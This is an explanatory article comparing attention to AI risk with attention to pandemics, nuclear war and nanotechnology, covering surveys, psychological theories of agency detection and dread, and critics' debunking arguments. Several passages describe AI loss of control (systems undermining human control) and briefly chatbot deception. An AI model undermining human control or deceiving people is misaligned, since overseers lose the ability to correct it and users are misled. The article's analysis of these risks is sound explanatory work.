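# Public and expert attention to AI risk compared with other technological hazards

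## What is being compared, and how can attention be measured?

Some scientists believe that artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe, as could nuclear weapons, engineered germs and advanced forms of nanotechnology. People disagree about how much worry each of these deserves. Sceptics about AI risk in particular point out that people tend to see a purposeful agent behind events even where there is none (agency detection) and to attribute human motives and feelings to things that are not human (anthropomorphism). They conclude that a hostile artificial mind is the sort of danger people would imagine, and that worrying about it takes attention away from better-established dangers.

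That argument makes two claims. The first is that fear of hostile AI is an anthropomorphic bias, a systematic error that comes from treating a machine as if it had a human mind. The second is that AI gets more attention than it deserves compared with more concrete dangers, usually nanotechnology, pandemics or nuclear war. Either claim could be true without the other. People might fear AI for bad reasons and still give it too little attention, or they might reason about it soundly and still neglect other dangers.

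### An old comparison

Like sceptics, people who worry about AI compare it with other hazards, and they have done so for decades. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired* by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, treated genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (by which Joy meant intelligent robots) as one problem because their products might copy themselves. Joy argued that a single self-copying robot, organism or nanomachine could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy also thought the new technologies would be easier to obtain than nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and closely guarded information. With the newer tools, knowledge alone might be enough for a small group to do great harm.

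Later lists kept the grouping, with changes. Common Dreams' *This is How the World Ends* (2015) reproduced a list of twelve global risks that classed synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI as "emerging" risks, and nuclear war and pandemics as current ones. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020) had chapters on nuclear warfare, biological and chemical warfare, pandemics and AI, but none on nanotechnology. The US Congress also left out nanotechnology when it ordered an assessment of six hazards. The resulting study by RAND (2024), a research organisation, covers AI, asteroids and comets, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

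The best-known comparison is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories asked that reducing the risk of extinction from AI become "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some signatories had worked on the other hazards, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Critics replied that AI companies had something to gain from advertising the power of their products.

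The signatories put AI in the same class of priority as pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not estimate how likely any of the three is. Many readers took the sentence to claim more than that. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) did go further, describing the extinction risk from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, noted that the public had given pandemics little attention before COVID-19, and he wanted institutions in place for AI before a comparable shock.

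### The hazards

AI poses at least two different dangers. The first, loss of control, is harm from AI systems that their operators cannot stop from pursuing unintended aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. It lists three conditions: a system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must deploy it with enough access to do damage. Using evidence up to December 2025, the report judged that existing systems did not meet the first condition, mainly because they could not work alone for long enough. It added that the length of task an AI agent can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a disaster is, and some think it could lead to human extinction.

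Misuse, the second danger, is the deliberate use of a technology to hurt others, and it can happen even when the technology remains under human control. Criminals and state-linked hackers already use general-purpose AI in their attacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. During 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In April 2026 scientists at a London meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The two dangers can overlap, since a person could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control.

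Nanotechnology, which is work with matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, also covers two separate worries. The first is molecular manufacturing, a proposal to build objects atom by atom with nanoscale machines. In the worst case, known as grey goo, self-copying nanomachines would multiply out of control and consume the environment. Nobody has built such machines. The second worry is that nanoparticles, which are ordinary industrial materials, may be toxic to people and wildlife. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) called for immediate research on this toxicity, while describing nanoparticles as one small area of the field. Toxic dust is a matter for workplace and product regulation, so listing nanotechnology as a threat to civilisation makes sense only if the entry refers to something like molecular manufacturing.

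Pandemics may be natural or engineered. Natural ones have the longest record of any hazard compared here. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people, and COVID-19 killed millions. An engineered pandemic would come from a pathogen that people had made or modified, and then released on purpose or by accident. No undisputed case exists, but researchers have accidentally made a virus deadlier by modifying it. Around 2000, Australian researchers trying to sterilise mice altered the mousepox virus, and the new strain killed even vaccinated animals.

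Nuclear war is the usual benchmark, because nobody doubts that the weapons exist or that they work. The United States used two of them on Japanese cities in 1945. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) put the global stockpile at about 12,300 weapons in 2025, with more than 11,800 held by five states. Nuclear war is a less useful benchmark for extinction, however. In the RAND assessment, Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues conclude that it is unlikely to wipe out humanity.

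That conclusion depends on a distinction in the law behind the assessment. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the statutory definitions. An existential risk is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Under these definitions, a nuclear war could easily be a global catastrophe without being an existential one. Philosophers often use "existential" more broadly, to include the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects.

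Calling one of these dangers more concrete than another can mean at least three things. The danger may have already killed people, scientists may understand how it causes harm, or the device or organism that would do the harm may already exist.

| Hazard | Past catastrophe | Mechanism | Device or agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural pandemic | Yes, repeatedly | Well understood | Exists, and new pathogens keep emerging |
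| Nuclear war | Two cities in 1945, no exchange between nuclear powers | Blast and radiation well understood, climate effects less so | Exists in the thousands |
| Engineered pandemic | No undisputed case | Largely understood | Methods exist |
| AI misuse | Crime and cyberattacks, no global catastrophe | Understood for cyberattacks, debated for weapons | Exists |
| AI loss of control | No | Theory and laboratory studies | AI systems exist; none has shown all the needed abilities |
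| Molecular manufacturing | No | Theory | Does not exist |

Natural pandemics and nuclear war are more concrete than loss of control in all of these senses. Molecular manufacturing is less concrete than either AI danger, so it is a poor example of a more concrete alternative to worrying about AI. Concreteness also does not determine how dangerous something is, since atomic bombs had killed no one before 1945.

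### Measuring attention

Attention takes several forms. One is stated concern, which a survey can record by asking people to rate dangers one at a time. The Pew Research Center did this in March 2025 with 3,605 American adults, and seven in ten called the spread of false information online a major threat to the country. Such questions don't make respondents choose between dangers, so a worried person can call every item on the list a major threat. RAND has also surveyed the public about the same six hazards that Congress chose, in *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*.

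In some surveys, respondents choose one danger from a list instead of rating each one. In the survey behind the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*, Americans did both. They first rated a range of threats to the United States, then chose which of five dangers most threatened humanity: climate change, nuclear war, a pandemic, AI or an asteroid. More of them chose nuclear war than any other danger. Such choices show only how dangers rank against each other, so a danger can fall in the ranking during a war or an epidemic even if nobody fears it less. The results also depend on the list, because respondents can't choose a danger it omits, such as nanotechnology.

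Neither method captures salience, which is how readily a danger comes to mind without prompting. Salience and prompted concern can diverge widely, as they do for nuclear weapons. According to the FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016), nuclear weapons ranked exceptionally low among the American public's concerns, and most people gave them little thought. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, also treats low salience as a basic feature of public attitudes to them. Yet nuclear war ranked first in the Chicago Council's question. Both findings can be true if people rarely think about nuclear war but find it terrible once an interviewer mentions it. The same could be true of AI, and a poll that mentions AI by name cannot rule it out.

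Even one person can show high concern on one measure and low concern on another. For example, someone can believe that a catastrophe is likely but feel calm about it and do nothing. Kause and colleagues separate beliefs (such as how likely a nuclear war is) from feelings such as worry, actions such as writing to a representative or giving money, and actual knowledge of the weapons and the policies around them.

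Other measures track institutions, including the press. News volume can be counted easily but is hard to interpret, because most articles about AI concern products, jobs or share prices rather than catastrophe. Some counts of harm also depend on news coverage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* takes its figures from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which draws on press reports, so a rise in recorded incidents may partly reflect a rise in coverage.

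Publication counts depend heavily on who sorts the articles. Kause and colleagues searched two databases for studies of how people respond to nuclear weapons and found 18,505 results after removing duplicates, but only 256 articles remained after screening. Counting every search result would have made the field look about 70 times larger. Screening also required judgement. Two team members agreed so poorly on their first batch of articles that they rewrote the criteria. The 256 articles cover public reactions, so their number doesn't measure how much research goes into preventing nuclear war.

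Measuring attention by spending requires deciding which spending is meant to reduce the risk. A government can spend a great deal on modernising its warheads without reducing the danger from them, and the money a company spends on training a more powerful AI model is not spending on safety. Counts of laws and treaties can also mislead, because they don't show whether the hazard has been reduced. In 2017, 122 states agreed on a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and it has been in force since 2021. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined, and they still have their warheads.

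There is also some double counting. Moon and colleagues discuss nuclear war and pandemics again in their chapter on AI, because AI could make both more likely or more severe. A grant to stop language models from helping people build a virus could go under AI or pandemics. If it goes under AI, money will appear to have moved away from pandemics when it has not.

### What would make attention excessive

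Saying that a risk gets too much attention implies a standard for how much it should get, and people who argue about AI often don't state theirs. The most obvious standard is probability, with likelier dangers getting more attention. Another is severity. The two combine naturally into expected loss, which is the chance of an event multiplied by the harm it would do.

A modest disagreement about a tiny probability, or about the value of future generations, can change which of two dangers has the higher expected loss. Suppose that one danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance this century of killing all eight billion people, and another has an even chance of killing ten million. Their expected losses are eight million and five million deaths. If the probability of the first were 1 in 10,000 instead, its expected loss would fall to 800,000, well below that of the second. But if the count included people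 who would never be born after an extinction, the first might again have a far higher expected loss.

That sensitivity is a serious problem for AI, because experts disagree most about the probability. Moon and colleagues, who assessed all six hazards for the US government, chose not to focus on probabilities.

Expected loss still leaves out tractability, the degree to which extra effort would reduce the danger. By that standard, a supervolcano deserves less attention than its death toll alone might justify, since nobody knows how to stop an eruption. The remaining standard is neglect. If few people work on a problem, the next researcher or the next million dollars will probably achieve more there than in a crowded field. Neglect has to be judged separately for each kind of attention, because AI might take up too many headlines and, in the same year, have too few people working on how to keep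 it under control.

Timing complicates all four standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may adopt measures that fail or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed. Past deaths are the best evidence that a danger is real, but a rule that allotted attention by past deaths would have given none to nuclear weapons before the bombing of Hiroshima.

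## Why might a hostile mind frighten people more than a germ?

Pandemics have killed far more people than AI has, even though viruses have no intentions. If people still find a hostile machine more frightening, the reason must lie in human psychology. The psychologist Steven Pinker and other sceptics suspect that people project human motives onto AI. Researchers have also proposed that people see agents where there are none, that they exaggerate intentional harms, and that a thinking machine conflicts with a basic intuition about minds. Two rival theories explain alarm about technology without assuming that people imagine an enemy.

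### Seeing agents

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, psychologists at Smith College, showed students a short film. As described in *A Study of Apparent Behavior*, it showed a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. When asked to write down what happened, most of the 34 students described the shapes as living characters, usually people and in two cases birds, according to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*. In the 1944 results reproduced in UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, 97% of the descriptions portrayed the large triangle as aggressive or a bully.

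*Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection* (Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen, 2024) points out that Heider and Simmel arranged the movements in their film to tell a story. The students recognised signs of purpose that the filmmakers had put there, so the film is weaker evidence that people see minds everywhere than writers often claim.

The stronger claim comes from the study of religion, where the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that people make sense of an ambiguous world by looking for humans first, because other humans matter so much to them. This would explain why people once heard an angry god in the thunder. In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett extended the idea from humans to any purposeful creature, and proposed that evolution had given people a "hyperactive agency detection device".

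Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) set out the reasoning in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*. If someone hears a branch break in a dark forest, running from nothing wastes a little energy, while ignoring a predator may be fatal. Suppose that ignoring a predator does 100 times as much harm as running from nothing. Running is then the better choice whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%, even though nearly all runs at that threshold will be false alarms. Natural selection should therefore favour creatures that over-react.

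This calculation can justify running away even when one doesn't believe a predator is there. It is also a respectable argument for precaution. A person who worries about an unlikely AI catastrophe because it would do so much harm may be weighing the stakes correctly.

If the agent-detection device exists and evolved for protection, frightened people should see more agents that aren't there. Maij and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 233 participants. They frightened people with threatening pictures, horror music or a dark basement in virtual reality, then asked them to pick out a walking figure among moving dots, pick out speech in noise, or judge whether shapes were moving intentionally. Fear did not increase false detections. In the dot and speech tasks, participants leaned towards answering that nobody was there.

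One weakness of these experiments was that the frightening material had nothing to do with the agents people were looking for. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen avoided this problem by sending participants into an empty, foggy virtual forest for five minutes, with instructions to press a button whenever they noticed one of the beings that supposedly lived there. Half the participants had heard that the beings were hostile, and the rest that they were neutral. Among the 199 people in the final sample, those expecting hostile beings averaged 4.89 false sightings and the others 3.08. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .060), and a further test could not rule out a meaningful effect, so the experiment neither confirmed nor refuted the theory. Anxious participants reported more beings, but they filled in the anxiety questionnaire after the walk,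 and seeing things in the fog may have made them anxious.

The main alternative to Barrett's device is Marc Andersen's proposal that people see agents where they expect them and where the sensory evidence is poor. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) tested this in *I see moving people*. They asked 74 participants to watch clouds of moving dots and say whether each contained a walking person. Half of the clouds did, but the researchers told one group that 75% did and the other that 25% did. The group told 75% said "yes" more often, and the gap was widest when the display was noisiest. Noise by itself made people more likely to say "no", the opposite of what Barrett's theory suggests. The false information had no detectable effect on the 26 participants who guessed the study's purpose early on.

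If Andersen's account is right, an agency bias would lead people to see hostile machines only after they had learned to expect them, perhaps from films. Someone raised on different stories would have different fears.

Seeing a figure in the fog is also very different from believing that future machines may escape human control. In *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, Bracanović (2026) connects the two for one profession, arguing that over-detection of agency helps to explain why AI ethicists treat too many developments as pressing moral problems. Bracanović concedes that no study has examined whether ethicists have this bias, and relies on circumstantial evidence. This includes the frequent use of words like "beliefs" and "intentions" in academic writing about AI, and a Google engineer's claim in 2022 that the chatbot LaMDA had some form of awareness.

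Bracanović also assumes that today's AI systems are not agents in any meaningful sense, because they lack intentions, emotions and desires. The claim that people over-detect agency in AI depends on this assumption, because seeing agency that is really there is not an error. Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues (2021), in *Socio‑cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*, deny that AI systems are conscious but accept that a system can act intelligently towards a goal. On their view, people would be mistaken to think that a game-playing program hates its opponent, but not to expect it to work towards winning.

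Seeing a mind in a machine does not always lead to fear. Laakasuo and colleagues describe people who feel sorry for a robot dog when someone kicks it, and others who stroke and confide in care robots. Anthropomorphism may produce affection as easily as alarm, so it does not fully explain why people imagine a hostile mind. Bad outcomes might help explain this. In a bargaining experiment that Maij and colleagues cite, players were more likely to think they faced a human rather than a computer when they did badly.

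### The weight of intention

People also seem to judge the same damage to be greater when someone meant to cause it. The best evidence comes from *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013). In the first experiment, participants (80 of them, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*) read about a chief executive whose poor investment cost employees part of their pay. Some read that the executive had invested badly on purpose, so that staff would work harder for future profits, while others read that it was an honest mistake. Employees lost the same amount in both versions, but participants who thought the loss was deliberate judged it more damaging.

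Two further experiments measured the exaggeration. Participants read about a town with a severe water shortage, watched a series of costs flash on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, and then estimated the total. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, people who believed a drought had caused the shortage came within about $100 of the correct total, while those who believed a man had diverted the water on purpose overestimated it by about $2,200. The error persisted even when participants were paid for accuracy.

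Ames and Fiske found that the desire to blame someone statistically accounted for the whole effect. If so, a hostile machine should seem especially harmful only to people who think the machine or its builder deserves blame. The experiments also concerned human wrongdoers and damage that had already happened, whereas most of the disagreement about AI is over how likely a future harm is.

Legal training does not seem to stop people from rating intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared judges, attorneys and laypeople, who rated the severity of various harms from 1 to 9. All three groups rated the intentional harms higher, although the intentional and accidental harms covered an equivalent range of damage. The judges and attorneys differed from laypeople mainly in rating accidents as less harmful.

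Harm caused by humans can provoke a stronger reaction even when it isn't deliberate. In four experiments reported in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) found that people judged the same bad outcome more harshly when humans rather than nature had caused it. In one description, quoted by Siegrist (2018), oil leaked from a platform and killed more than 1,200 birds. In the other version, oil seeped naturally through cracks in the seabed and killed the same number. Neither version mentioned malice. How people felt about the event accounted for the difference in their judgements.

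This effect would make an AI disaster seem worse than a natural pandemic with the same death toll. But it would do the same for a laboratory leak or a nanomachine accident, so it cannot explain why AI would frighten people more than other technologies do.

### Threats with a face

In a 2006 essay for the *Los Angeles Times*, the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert used similar ideas to explain why people neglect climate change. He argued that human brains are highly tuned to other people and their intentions, so people respond immediately to a plot by a human enemy. Climate change has no such enemy behind it. He gave three other reasons for the neglect: climate change does not offend people's moral feelings as a disgusting act does, it seems to threaten the future rather than the present, and it happens too slowly to notice.

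AI sets off some of these four triggers but not others. A robot that wants to kill people has a face and an intention, and it would surely cause outrage. But an AI catastrophe also seems to lie in the future, and if it came about because people gradually handed over more decisions to machines, it would be as slow and faceless as climate change. A pandemic has no face either, but once it arrives it is sudden and nearby. Gilbert's argument therefore implies that AI alarms people only when they picture it as an enemy about to attack.

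In an essay for the online forum Edge, the advertising executive Rory Sutherland argues that for most of human evolution, the threats people could see and avoid were animals and other humans, roughly their own size, that wanted to hurt them. People limited infection through revulsion and social customs without knowing that germs existed. They fear an escaped tiger without any advertising, but companies have spent billions on advertisements that dramatise bacteria.

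Sutherland also thinks that such instincts can make people too relaxed about technology. An early driverless car had a small, wide-eyed front with a button nose that made it look like a puppy, though its looks had no bearing on how dangerous it was. If appearance determines how people react, they would probably fear a friendly-looking AI system less than it deserves and a sinister-looking one more.

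### A machine that thinks

In *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, an opinion piece for the Los Angeles Times, Northeastern University psychologist Iris Berent offers an explanation that applies to AI in particular. Berent starts from the different ways people understand objects and minds. People expect objects to move only when something touches them, so a ball that began to roll by itself would astonish anyone. They explain what a person does by beliefs and goals, so nobody is surprised when someone gets up from the sofa and walks to the fridge. According to Berent, most adults know that thinking takes place in the brain, yet they still feel that mind and matter are separate.

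A thinking machine does not fit this division, because it is made of metal and plastic but acts on information. Berent argues that people find this contradiction hard to tolerate, so they imagine that the machine has an immaterial mind rather than accept that matter can think. The mixture frightens them, and they mistake their fear for a threat from the machine. Berent finds the same pattern in stories much older than computers, such as those of Frankenstein's monster and the golem, a clay figure brought to life by magic, in which the creature rebels.

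The stories do show that people feared artificial servants long before any existed. The rest of the explanation is less well supported. Berent cites psychological testing for the claim that people intuitively separate mind from matter, but no experiment showing that this intuition makes anyone afraid of AI. The contradiction could also lead people to see AI as something few of them fear, such as a toy. Laakasuo and colleagues start from much the same problem, that AI fits none of the categories human minds evolved with, and conclude that people sort AI systems inconsistently as animals, tools, toys or children.

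Berent accepts that none of this proves a robot rebellion impossible. The separate argument that such scenarios are "nowhere in sight" is weaker now than when it was made. It relied on failures such as the voice assistant Siri listing McDonald's restaurants when someone asked for restaurants that were not McDonald's, a request that a current language model would handle easily.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

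The psychometric paradigm explains how risky a hazard feels by the qualities people see in it, and it doesn't require the hazard to be an enemy. It asks people directly about their perceptions, using rating scales. Risk analysts can instead calculate expected losses, but *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that it is difficult to model the probabilities and consequences accurately and to link the result to how individuals respond.

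Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues began this work in 1978. They had volunteers rate 30 activities and technologies on nine qualities, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it can kill many people at once, whether it is new and how well science understands it. Averaging the answers gives each hazard a score on each quality. The researchers then look for qualities that rise and fall together from one hazard to the next. Risks that seem uncontrollable, for example, also tend to seem catastrophic. A statistical method called factor analysis replaces these overlapping qualities with a few underlying scores. With two factors, each rating, measured from the average for all hazards, is approximately:

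rating = (a × dread) + (b × unfamiliarity)

Each hazard has a score for dread and a score for unfamiliarity. Each quality has weights, a and b, that show how closely it is associated with each factor. Researchers chose the name "dread" because the qualities with large weights on that factor were being uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and dangerous to future generations. "Unfamiliarity", which Slovic called "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. In the best-known version of Slovic's map, published in 1987, dread predicted how risky laypeople thought a hazard was, and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it, better than unfamiliarity did.

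Nuclear power was far out on both factors in Slovic's map. For the other hazards, the definitions suggest where they belong, although these positions are inferences rather than measured scores:

- **Pandemics** should score high on dread. Their unfamiliarity varies, since influenza is an old disease but a new pathogen is mysterious at first.
- **Nanotechnology** should score high on unfamiliarity, because it is new, invisible and obscure to most people. It would score high on dread only among people who have grey goo in mind.
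- **AI** has no single position. A translation app is familiar and people choose to use it, but loss of control would be new, involuntary, catastrophic and, by definition, uncontrollable.

The theory predicts strong alarm about loss of control even from someone who thinks of the machine as a runaway reactor and believes it has no feelings about humans. This seriously weakens the case for treating the alarm as proof of anthropomorphism.

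Familiarity can also make people too calm. In the mid-Atlantic United States, wind and storms caused the greatest financial losses and the most deaths between 1960 and 2009 but frightened people less than extreme heat, according to Carbon Brief's *Why dread not dollar losses decrees how we react to climate risks*. Usefulness has a similar effect. Across many technologies, people rate the ones they find beneficial as safer, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). A popular AI assistant might therefore make its users less worried about AI in general, even if it has no bearing on how dangerous more capable systems would be.

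The weak point of the psychometric paradigm is that dread is already a kind of fear, so finding that people fear what they dread is less informative than it seems. The other qualities grouped with dread, such as being involuntary and catastrophic, make the finding more informative.

### Victims and government

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, doubts that misperception explains much of what the public wants done about risks. For *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 dangers, from cancer to extraterrestrials. Respondents saw two risks at a time and chose, for instance, which one killed more Americans, which worried them more, which was more unfair to its victims, and which the government should spend more to reduce. A risk's score on each question was the share of its comparisons in which respondents chose it.

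Respondents knew roughly which risks were deadly, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual deaths. But perceived harm alone explained only about a third of the variation in spending priorities, whereas harm, unfairness and government responsibility together explained 83%. In Friedman's fuller model, a risk that won 10 percentage points more of its comparisons on unfairness won about 4 points more on spending priority, all else equal. The figure was about 3 points for government responsibility and about 1 for harm.

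Terrorism is the clearest case. Respondents ranked it third in spending priority, second for unfairness and second for government responsibility, but only 51st in perceived deaths. Even 51st was too high. Friedman's list included 69 risks that each killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, and terrorism belonged below all of them because it kills about as many people as lightning does. Ames and Fiske's work gives reason to expect this kind of exaggeration, but the exaggeration is far too small to explain why terrorism ranked near the top for spending.

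Intention still matters in Friedman's account, but as part of a moral judgement. In a follow-up survey, respondents said their views on fairness depended partly on whether someone had inflicted the risk deliberately. A voter can care more about murder than about falls while knowing that falls kill more people. However, Friedman's results are correlations, and people may cite fairness to justify spending they favour for other reasons.

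The survey dates from the late 2010s, before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to current opinion about AI. It is still useful for testing the theories, because it covered most of the hazards compared here. The table gives each hazard's rank out of 100, where 1 is the highest.

| Risk | Worry | Disaster potential | Unfairness to victims | Government responsibility | Spending priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
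| Nuclear war | 7 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 21 |
| Biological terrorism | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Pandemics | 23 | 22 | 15 | 19 | 37 |
| Nuclear meltdowns | 29 | 40 | 29 | 9 | 49 |
| Artificial intelligence | 90 | 97 | 93 | 69 | 88 |
| Nanotechnology | 97 | 98 | 99 | 61 | 89 |

Biological terrorism and pandemics both kill people with germs. Respondents thought the two had caused about the same number of deaths in the previous year, but they worried more about biological terrorism and gave it a much higher priority. This fits the idea that a human enemy makes a germ more frightening. However, disease can worry people greatly without an enemy. Cancer ranked first for worry, ahead of terrorism, and heart disease ranked third. Ordinary bacterial infections ranked 12th.

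AI ranked near the bottom, next to nanotechnology. If the words "artificial intelligence" had made most people think of a hostile mind, the theories about agents and intentions would have predicted a much higher rank. Respondents may have been thinking of voice assistants, or they may have pictured a robot uprising and thought it absurd. Either way, any instinctive fear of artificial minds was too weak to show up when people compared AI with other dangers.

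### What the theories predict about AI

The most useful disagreement between the theories concerns a failure that nobody intended, in which an AI system does great damage while pursuing a badly chosen goal. Ames and Fiske's results suggest that people would judge the damage to be smaller than if the machine had seemed malicious. Gilbert's argument also suggests that people would neglect such a failure, because it involves no enemy. If either is right, people's preoccupation with malice could make them worry too little about AI.

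Laakasuo and colleagues give further reasons to expect complacency. People often reassure themselves that a computer does only what its programmers told it to do. That is true in a sense, but the programmers may not be able to foresee the result. When a system learns by trial and error to maximise a score, its behaviour also depends on the environment in which it learns, and nobody specifies that behaviour in advance. Stock-trading algorithms, which usually work reliably, have set off sudden market crashes when they interacted in ways their makers had not tested. The researchers also think people tend to assume technology is good because humans designed it for a purpose. Their paper is a review with a theoretical argument, so these remain hypotheses about how people think of AI.

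The psychometric paradigm predicts the opposite, because a system nobody can stop should cause dread whether or not it intends harm. An experiment could decide between the two predictions by describing the same AI disaster twice, once with a hostile machine and once with an indifferent one, much as Ames and Fiske did with the water shortage.

| Theory | AI compared with pandemics | AI compared with nanotechnology | Unintended AI failure |
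| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-detection of agents (Guthrie, Barrett) | More fear of AI | More fear of AI | Fear if people mistake it for a purposeful attack |
| Expectation of agents (Andersen) | Depends on what people have learned to expect | Depends on what people have learned to expect | Little fear unless people expect a hostile machine |
| Weight of intention (Ames and Fiske) | A hostile AI seems worse than a natural pandemic, but not worse than a deliberate one | A hostile AI seems worse than a nanotechnology accident | Under-feared |
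| Human causes (Siegrist and Sütterlin) | AI seems worse than a natural pandemic | No difference | Seems worse than an equal natural disaster |
| Threats with a face (Gilbert) | More fear of AI if the enemy seems close | More fear of AI | Under-feared, especially if gradual |
| Mind and matter (Berent) | More fear of AI | More fear of AI, since nanomachines do not seem to think | Less fear than of a rebellion |
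| Missing category (Laakasuo and colleagues) | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Under-feared |
| Dread and unfamiliarity (Slovic) | Similar dread if AI seems catastrophic, with more unfamiliarity | More fear of AI if it seems more catastrophic | Strong fear if nobody can control it |
| Victims and government (Friedman) | Lower priority for AI unless its victims seem wronged and government seems responsible | Similar priority while people judge the two alike | Depends on who seems responsible |

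## Does the argument for AI risk rest on imagining malicious machines?

Psychology might explain why people fear hostile machines, but it can't show that the danger is imaginary. To judge that, one has to check whether the arguments that AI is dangerous depend on a machine that hates humans or wants to rule them. Several prominent critics think these arguments do.

### The accusation

The best-known version comes from Pinker's 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and points out that being good at reaching goals doesn't determine which goals one has. He argues that humans combine intelligence with a desire to dominate rivals and accumulate resources only because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both traits in the same species. People who know no other advanced intelligence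 wrongly assume the traits always go together, and so expect a superhuman machine to treat them as they have treated weaker animals. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, similarly argues that nothing gives machines a drive to dominate.

Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a 2017 essay by a psychologist, offers an evolutionary explanation like Barrett's, but about hostile strangers. Before there were courts and laws, even tracks or an abandoned campsite could mean danger. A sophisticated weapon was a worse sign than a fishing pole, which might be why the most capable AI worries people most. The essay's evidence is that people also imagine other unfamiliar minds as hostile. Fictional aliens cross interstellar space to seize the things humans want, and in ghost stories ordinary people become psychopaths after death for no obvious reason.

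These examples are better evidence about storytelling than about why any particular researcher worries about AI. The essay is also out of date on the technology. It states that AI resembling the human nervous system, meaning neural networks, "can do almost nothing", but today's language models are neural networks.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who developed an evolutionary argument with Simon Friederich, says people confuse two meanings of the word "goal". According to Boudry, an evolved creature's goals are lasting drives tied to a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, while a computer's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no self. Creatures have selfish drives because natural selection favored genes that promoted their own spread. AI systems have not gone through that kind of selection, since developers decide which ones to keep,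 much as breeders decide which dogs to breed. Boudry applies the same test to deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the deception helps its genes spread. When a chatbot misleads someone, nothing about its own future depends on whether the deception works, so Boudry counts this as only the appearance of deception.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a different complaint in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), written when thousands of people had signed a petition to pause AI research for six months. He thinks people are suspicious of AI because it is different, as they have often been of foreigners. He attributes this partly to prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and partly to fear of change, which grows when people know little about what is coming. He expects developers to make AI systems think and act roughly like humans,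 because the systems have to fit into roles that humans designed for each other.

Pinker thinks that people who worry about AI imagine it as too human, while Hanson thinks they imagine it as too alien. Some people may make both mistakes, but evidence that people make one is not evidence that they make the other.

### A debunking argument

The critics have in common that they reason from where a belief came from to whether anyone should hold it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. In steps, it goes like this:

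1. People believe that advanced AI may turn against humans because of evolved habits, such as projecting human ambition onto other minds or distrusting strangers.
2. Those habits would produce the belief whether or not advanced AI was dangerous.
3. If a process would produce a belief whether or not it was true, the belief is unjustified unless there is independent evidence for it.
4. There is no good independent evidence that advanced AI may turn against humans.
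5. So the belief is unjustified.

Suppose a thermometer is stuck at 30 degrees. Someone who reads it and concludes that the room is at 30 degrees has no good reason to think so, because the thermometer would show the same number in a cold room. Discovering the fault undermines the belief but doesn't show that the room is cold. If a working thermometer also shows 30 degrees, the fault in the first one no longer matters.

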